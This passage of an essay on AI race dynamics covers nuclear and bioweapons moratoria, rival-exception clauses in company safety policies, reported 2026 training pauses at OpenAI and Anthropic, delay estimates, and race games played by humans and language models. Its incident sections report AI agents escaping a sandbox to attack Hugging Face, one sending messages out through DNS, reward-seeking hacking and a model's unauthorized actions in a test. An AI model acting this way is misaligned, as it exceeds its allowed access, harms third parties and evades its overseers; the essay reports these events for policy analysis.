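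An exemption would let companies agree to pause, but it would not make them keep their word. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Such a law would also let the government punish a developer that kept going. He doesn't expect Congress to pass one soon.

### A test moratorium and a secret weapons program

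Governments can make agreements without fearing antitrust lawsuits, but they still have to deal with cheating. In autumn 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. They had no inspectors and relied on instruments that could detect large explosions from far away. The moratorium lasted almost three years. By the time France, which had not joined it, tested its first bomb in 1960, the United States had declared itself free to resume testing after giving notice.

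At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing nuclear weapons, and it exploded a bomb on September 1. Everyone noticed immediately, but the Soviets had prepared in secret and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion humans have ever set off. The United States held a small underground test two weeks after the first Soviet one, but it did not begin a major series in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy resolved "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

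AI developers could prepare for the end of a pause in the same way. A company that had kept its research team together and its data ready might gain months on a rival that had moved its staff to other work. The rival would need to keep its own preparations up to date, even if it did not intend to break the pause.

The Biological Weapons Convention failed in a different way. When it took effect in 1975, the Soviet Union was a member, but the treaty provided for no inspections. By then, the Soviets were expanding their weapons program behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Other governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik,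 who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992, and nobody imposed a formal penalty.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but without inspections it could not prove this to the Soviets.

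A ban on very large training runs would be easier to police than the Biological Weapons Convention, because data centers are much harder to hide than laboratories. But research on better algorithms, like research on germs, can go on in ordinary buildings and has many legitimate uses. The Soviet bioweapons program stayed largely hidden for more than a decade even though it employed tens of thousands of people, and a secret AI project might need only a few dozen.

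## What companies and test subjects did when they could slow down

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted some of their training twice, without a treaty, inspectors or an antitrust exemption. Both companies had written safety policies that let them relax their precautions if a rival went ahead.

### Safety policies with exceptions for rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it requires. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective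 than the other AI developer".

The reasoning resembles Tan's argument about ruin. If a rival has already exposed everyone to a danger, OpenAI's own precautions prevent less of it. But the clause could spread one developer's carelessness to others. Suppose five developers have safeguards that score 10 on some scale, and one of them drops to 4. If the other four had this clause, each could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the fifth. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each developer would apply it alone and could reasonably think that its own change added little risk.

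In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. But under a footnote in the October 2024 version, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. If it did, it would acknowledge the danger and urge the US government to regulate.

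In February 2026, a third version dropped the promise to stop even if others continued. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones pressed ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Time reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders think both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If two developers are a few weeks apart, each might honestly believe the other is ahead, and such a promise would then stop neither.

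### Two earlier models that companies held back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but published only a small version because it feared people would misuse the full model. In August, two researchers who had studied at Brown University released their own replica of the full model. OpenAI released its full version in November.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic followed with Claude in March 2023. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The delayed release of Claude is probably the clearest example, since ChatGPT became a household name and Anthropic took about three years to overtake OpenAI in revenue.

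Rivals didn't wait in either case. But both companies held back only a finished model and continued their research, so these examples provide little evidence about what happens when a developer stops training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be closed off from the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents found a way out and hundreds of them joined the attack. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

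Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI brought in outside investigators, and that one of them, Redwood Research, concluded the agents were seeking high scores rather than carrying out a longer-term scheme. A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to get its reward by cheating or doing harm, and continuing the training before fixing this may make the behavior worse. OpenAI therefore had its own reasons to stop, whatever its rivals did.

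In late July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The company was also worried about Astra, a forthcoming model, because tests suggested it might have "critical" hacking abilities.

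OpenAI disclosed the pause on August 18, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the company was still slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI had designed new monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior and to trigger an automatic pause if staff couldn't resolve the alert in that time.

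### Anthropic's summer pause

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models. The pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model had kept treating its environment as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

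Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Nolan noted that Anthropic was only the second leading developer to reveal such a pause.

Both companies tied their pauses to their own incidents, and OpenAI discovered the attack eight days before the July letter in which AI employees asked for help with pacing. Some people in the industry nevertheless credited the letter for the pauses. The letter may have made it easier for executives to stop, or to admit that they had stopped, but there is no good way to separate its effect from the shock of the attacks.

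### OpenAI stops again

OpenAI's new controls failed within weeks. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent messages to a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. OpenAI published a report on the escape five days later and said it was pausing training of its most advanced models for a second time.

While it lasted, this pause was more restrictive than a halt to training alone because it also covered some internal use. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" until the company had strengthened its systems. Inference means running a trained model, so staff couldn't use those models to speed up other research.

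OpenAI didn't set a date for resuming. It said it would first confirm that it had closed the gap, then have testers attack the system to look for others. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also said the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing resources away from training. This shift is modest, but it could outlast the pause.

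### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic put off pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. It wanted the time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment. Amodei said the delay did not follow an accident. It will last at least six weeks, and ABC News reported that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

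Other research continued. Anthropic also paused general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Customers could still use existing models.

Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the 14-day wait restricts internal use of a model only if it "advances the frontier". Researchers can use older models in the meantime.

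Moving more than 100 engineers to safety work is still a plan, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). The move could slow capability research for longer than the six-week delay if the engineers come from that research and stay in their new jobs.

| Company and start | What stopped | How long | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
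| OpenAI, late July | Reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | August 18 |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Around September 1 |
| OpenAI, September | Training and running of its most capable models | Until new safeguards passed tests | September 25 |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | November 30 |

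Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the November delay is a real sacrifice. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, a reader, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another reader thought an employee would expose a pause that was only a cover for racing. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's earlier training plans could settle the question by comparing those plans with what the company did.

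### Whether rivals slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic paused at roughly the same time in the summer, but each was responding to its own incidents. OpenAI disclosed its first pause, which lasted two weeks, only after it ended, and Anthropic also seems to have waited until its pause was over. A company can't respond to a rival's pause it hasn't heard about, so these pauses were a poor test of whether one developer's example makes others slow down.

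It is also unclear whether OpenAI delayed a model in response to Anthropic's November delay. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Deutscher, they wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. This could sound as if OpenAI was matching Anthropic, but Lotz dates OpenAI's delay to September, when the agent escaped. OpenAI may have been referring to a pause it had already made.

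Neither company suffered an obvious loss from the summer pauses. In October, both were ahead of Google on Epoch AI's index, although Google had not announced a pause by early September. But much of the training for the models with those scores probably took place before the pauses, so any damage might appear only in later models.

OpenAI's first pause was also too short to set it back much. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for the length of task models can handle, stopping completely for two weeks would have put an equally advanced rival only about 9 percent ahead. OpenAI kept smaller runs going, so it probably lost less ground than that.

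The Hugging Face attack and the incidents around it slowed two of the leading companies, though only for weeks. Tan had predicted that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the companies' changes a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

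### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project estimated how far Anthropic's measures might postpone later milestones, and so did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of a takeoff, so the two sets of estimates don't independently confirm each other, and none of the figures is a measurement.

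| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
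| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The two-week wait does more than the six-week delay because it applies to every new frontier model, while the delay happens once and affects one stage of one model's training. During the six weeks, researchers can keep testing ideas with the models they have, and they may start the postponed run with better methods than they would have had in November. The estimate of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low, implies that a 42-day delay postpones danger by only about 5 to 7 percent of its length.

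A simplified calculation shows how a repeated wait adds up. Suppose each new model makes research m times as fast as the previous one did. If researchers have to use the old model for another w days, they still make progress, but at the lower speed. Each new model therefore costs them

w × (1 − 1/m) days.

If m is 2, a 14-day wait loses seven days per model, or 35 days over five models. The five models and the doubling are invented, so the closeness to Gould and Bostock's 37 days is partly luck. Häggström's total of 84 days for six models is probably too high, because he counted every day of waiting as lost. Under the formula, with m still at 2, half of each wait would be useful, and the total would be 42 days.

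The choice of milestone also matters, because superintelligence comes after the automation of AI research, which gives a wait more chances to slow progress. That probably explains most of the difference between the AI Futures Project's two weeks and Gould and Bostock's 37 days. A longer wait gains more time in total but less per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait gains 2.6 days per day of waiting, while a 60-day wait gains 2.1.

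Amodei hoped pacing could provide an extra year or two. Even the 60-day wait would gain only about four months, so Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals fall well short of that goal. If only one company waits, the gain may be even smaller, because a rival could reach the milestone first.

The AI Futures Project's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, who called the six-week delay very substantial. He was comparing it with the few months that separate American AI companies. If Anthropic releases its next model six weeks late, it may lose customers to OpenAI, even if the delay postpones dangerous AI by only a few days.

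### A race in the laboratory

Researchers can't make real AI companies race under different conditions, but they can ask people to play a game. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this with a two-player race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which they also co-wrote, describes and reproduces that game.

In every round, each player secretly chooses Safe or Unsafe. Safe moves a player forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5. The players also earn points each round:

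| Our points | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| We play Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| We play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Unsafe is therefore the dominant strategy in any single round. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, there is a 20 percent chance that it ends, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The player who is further ahead wins a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

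At the end of the game, a winner who has played Unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. The experimenters set this risk at 10, 60 or 90 percent for a winner who played Unsafe in every round, and it is half that for one who did so in half the rounds. The loser faces no such risk and keeps the points from each round.

These are a player's expected totals in a race that happens to last nine rounds:

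| Full risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| We play Unsafe once, rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At a risk of 10 percent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. At the higher risks, both do much better by playing Safe, but each is tempted to make one Unsafe move and take the whole prize. If the rival answers with an Unsafe move in the next round and both then return to Safe, they tie. At a risk of 90 percent, each then expects 54, so the first player gains nothing by playing Unsafe. But a player who plays Unsafe late in the race might still take the whole prize, because the race may end before the rival can respond.

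Before running the experiment, Domingos and Han preregistered a comparison of how people played at the two higher risks, 60 and 90 percent. They found no clear difference, although their mathematical model had predicted one. In the model, the most common strategy at a risk of 10 percent was to always play Unsafe. At 60 percent, it was to start with Unsafe and then copy the other player, and at 90 percent, to start with Safe and then copy.

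The lack of a clear difference is a reason not to assume that companies will race much less as soon as they think a catastrophe is more likely. People may still have responded slightly to the extra risk, since an experiment can miss a small effect. Both risks compared were also very high, so we can infer little about a change from, say, 5 to 20 percent.

In exploratory analyses, Domingos and Han linked later Unsafe choices to the opponent's previous move, to whether the player was ahead or behind, and to the player's own first move. They had not committed to these comparisons in advance, so some of the links could be due to chance. The first move also may not have caused the later ones, since a person who likes taking risks may play Unsafe both at the start and later.

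### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same race, and added versions with three to five players. They tested seven models, starting with 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs to check whether the models understood the game.

Some models recalled the rules well but were bad at tracking the race or calculating their expected earnings. Giving them the correct arithmetic changed how they played, and so did changing the answer format, even though the rules stayed the same. A model's choice of Safe or Unsafe may therefore reflect a misreading of the game rather than how cautious the model is.

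Models that played Unsafe about equally often could respond very differently to their opponents and to being ahead or behind. The effect of adding players varied from model to model, and the rules of the game make it harder to interpret. In each round, players share four points in proportion to their speed, and each Safe player gives up one point for safety. If everyone plays Safe, two players earn 1 point each, four earn nothing and five lose 0.2 each. Adding players therefore increases competition and also makes safety unprofitable from round to round.

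Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and instructions they tested. Their results are most useful as a warning to researchers who want to predict how companies will behave by having AI models play the executives.

### Role-playing a race

Other exercises give people more realistic choices. In the game Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and companies developing advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 of these games over four years.

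The facilitators saw players repeatedly negotiate international agreements and then struggle to maintain them. Weak cybersecurity often mattered, and unexpected crises could change how a game went. The events of 2026 fit that last observation, since the summer's pauses followed incidents that surprised the companies. But the report relies on facilitators' impressions and has no comparison group. A game's designers also decide how dangerous AI is and what crises can happen, so players may learn the designers' view of the world.

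### From players to companies

These games show that people sometimes respond to each other's moves, and the laboratory race can test one condition at a time. But the share of Unsafe moves is a poor predictor of how often companies will cut corners. Players risk points in a short game, while executives risk their companies and other people's lives. Executives also have to deal with a board, investors, staff and a government.

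The laboratory race differs from AI development most in who suffers from recklessness. In the game, only a winner can have a setback, so a player can escape the danger by losing. Suppose the full risk is 90 percent and a player's rival plays Unsafe for all nine rounds. The player can expect 7 points by doing the same, but keeps 16.6 points for certain by playing Safe once and finishing just behind. A developer that drops out of a real race can't escape a catastrophe caused by the winner, and the game leaves out this hazard externality.

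The game's players also see each other's choices at the end of every round and know the exact risk. OpenAI's rivals had to wait until August 18 for a public account of its July pause, and nobody could tell them how much danger the pause had removed.
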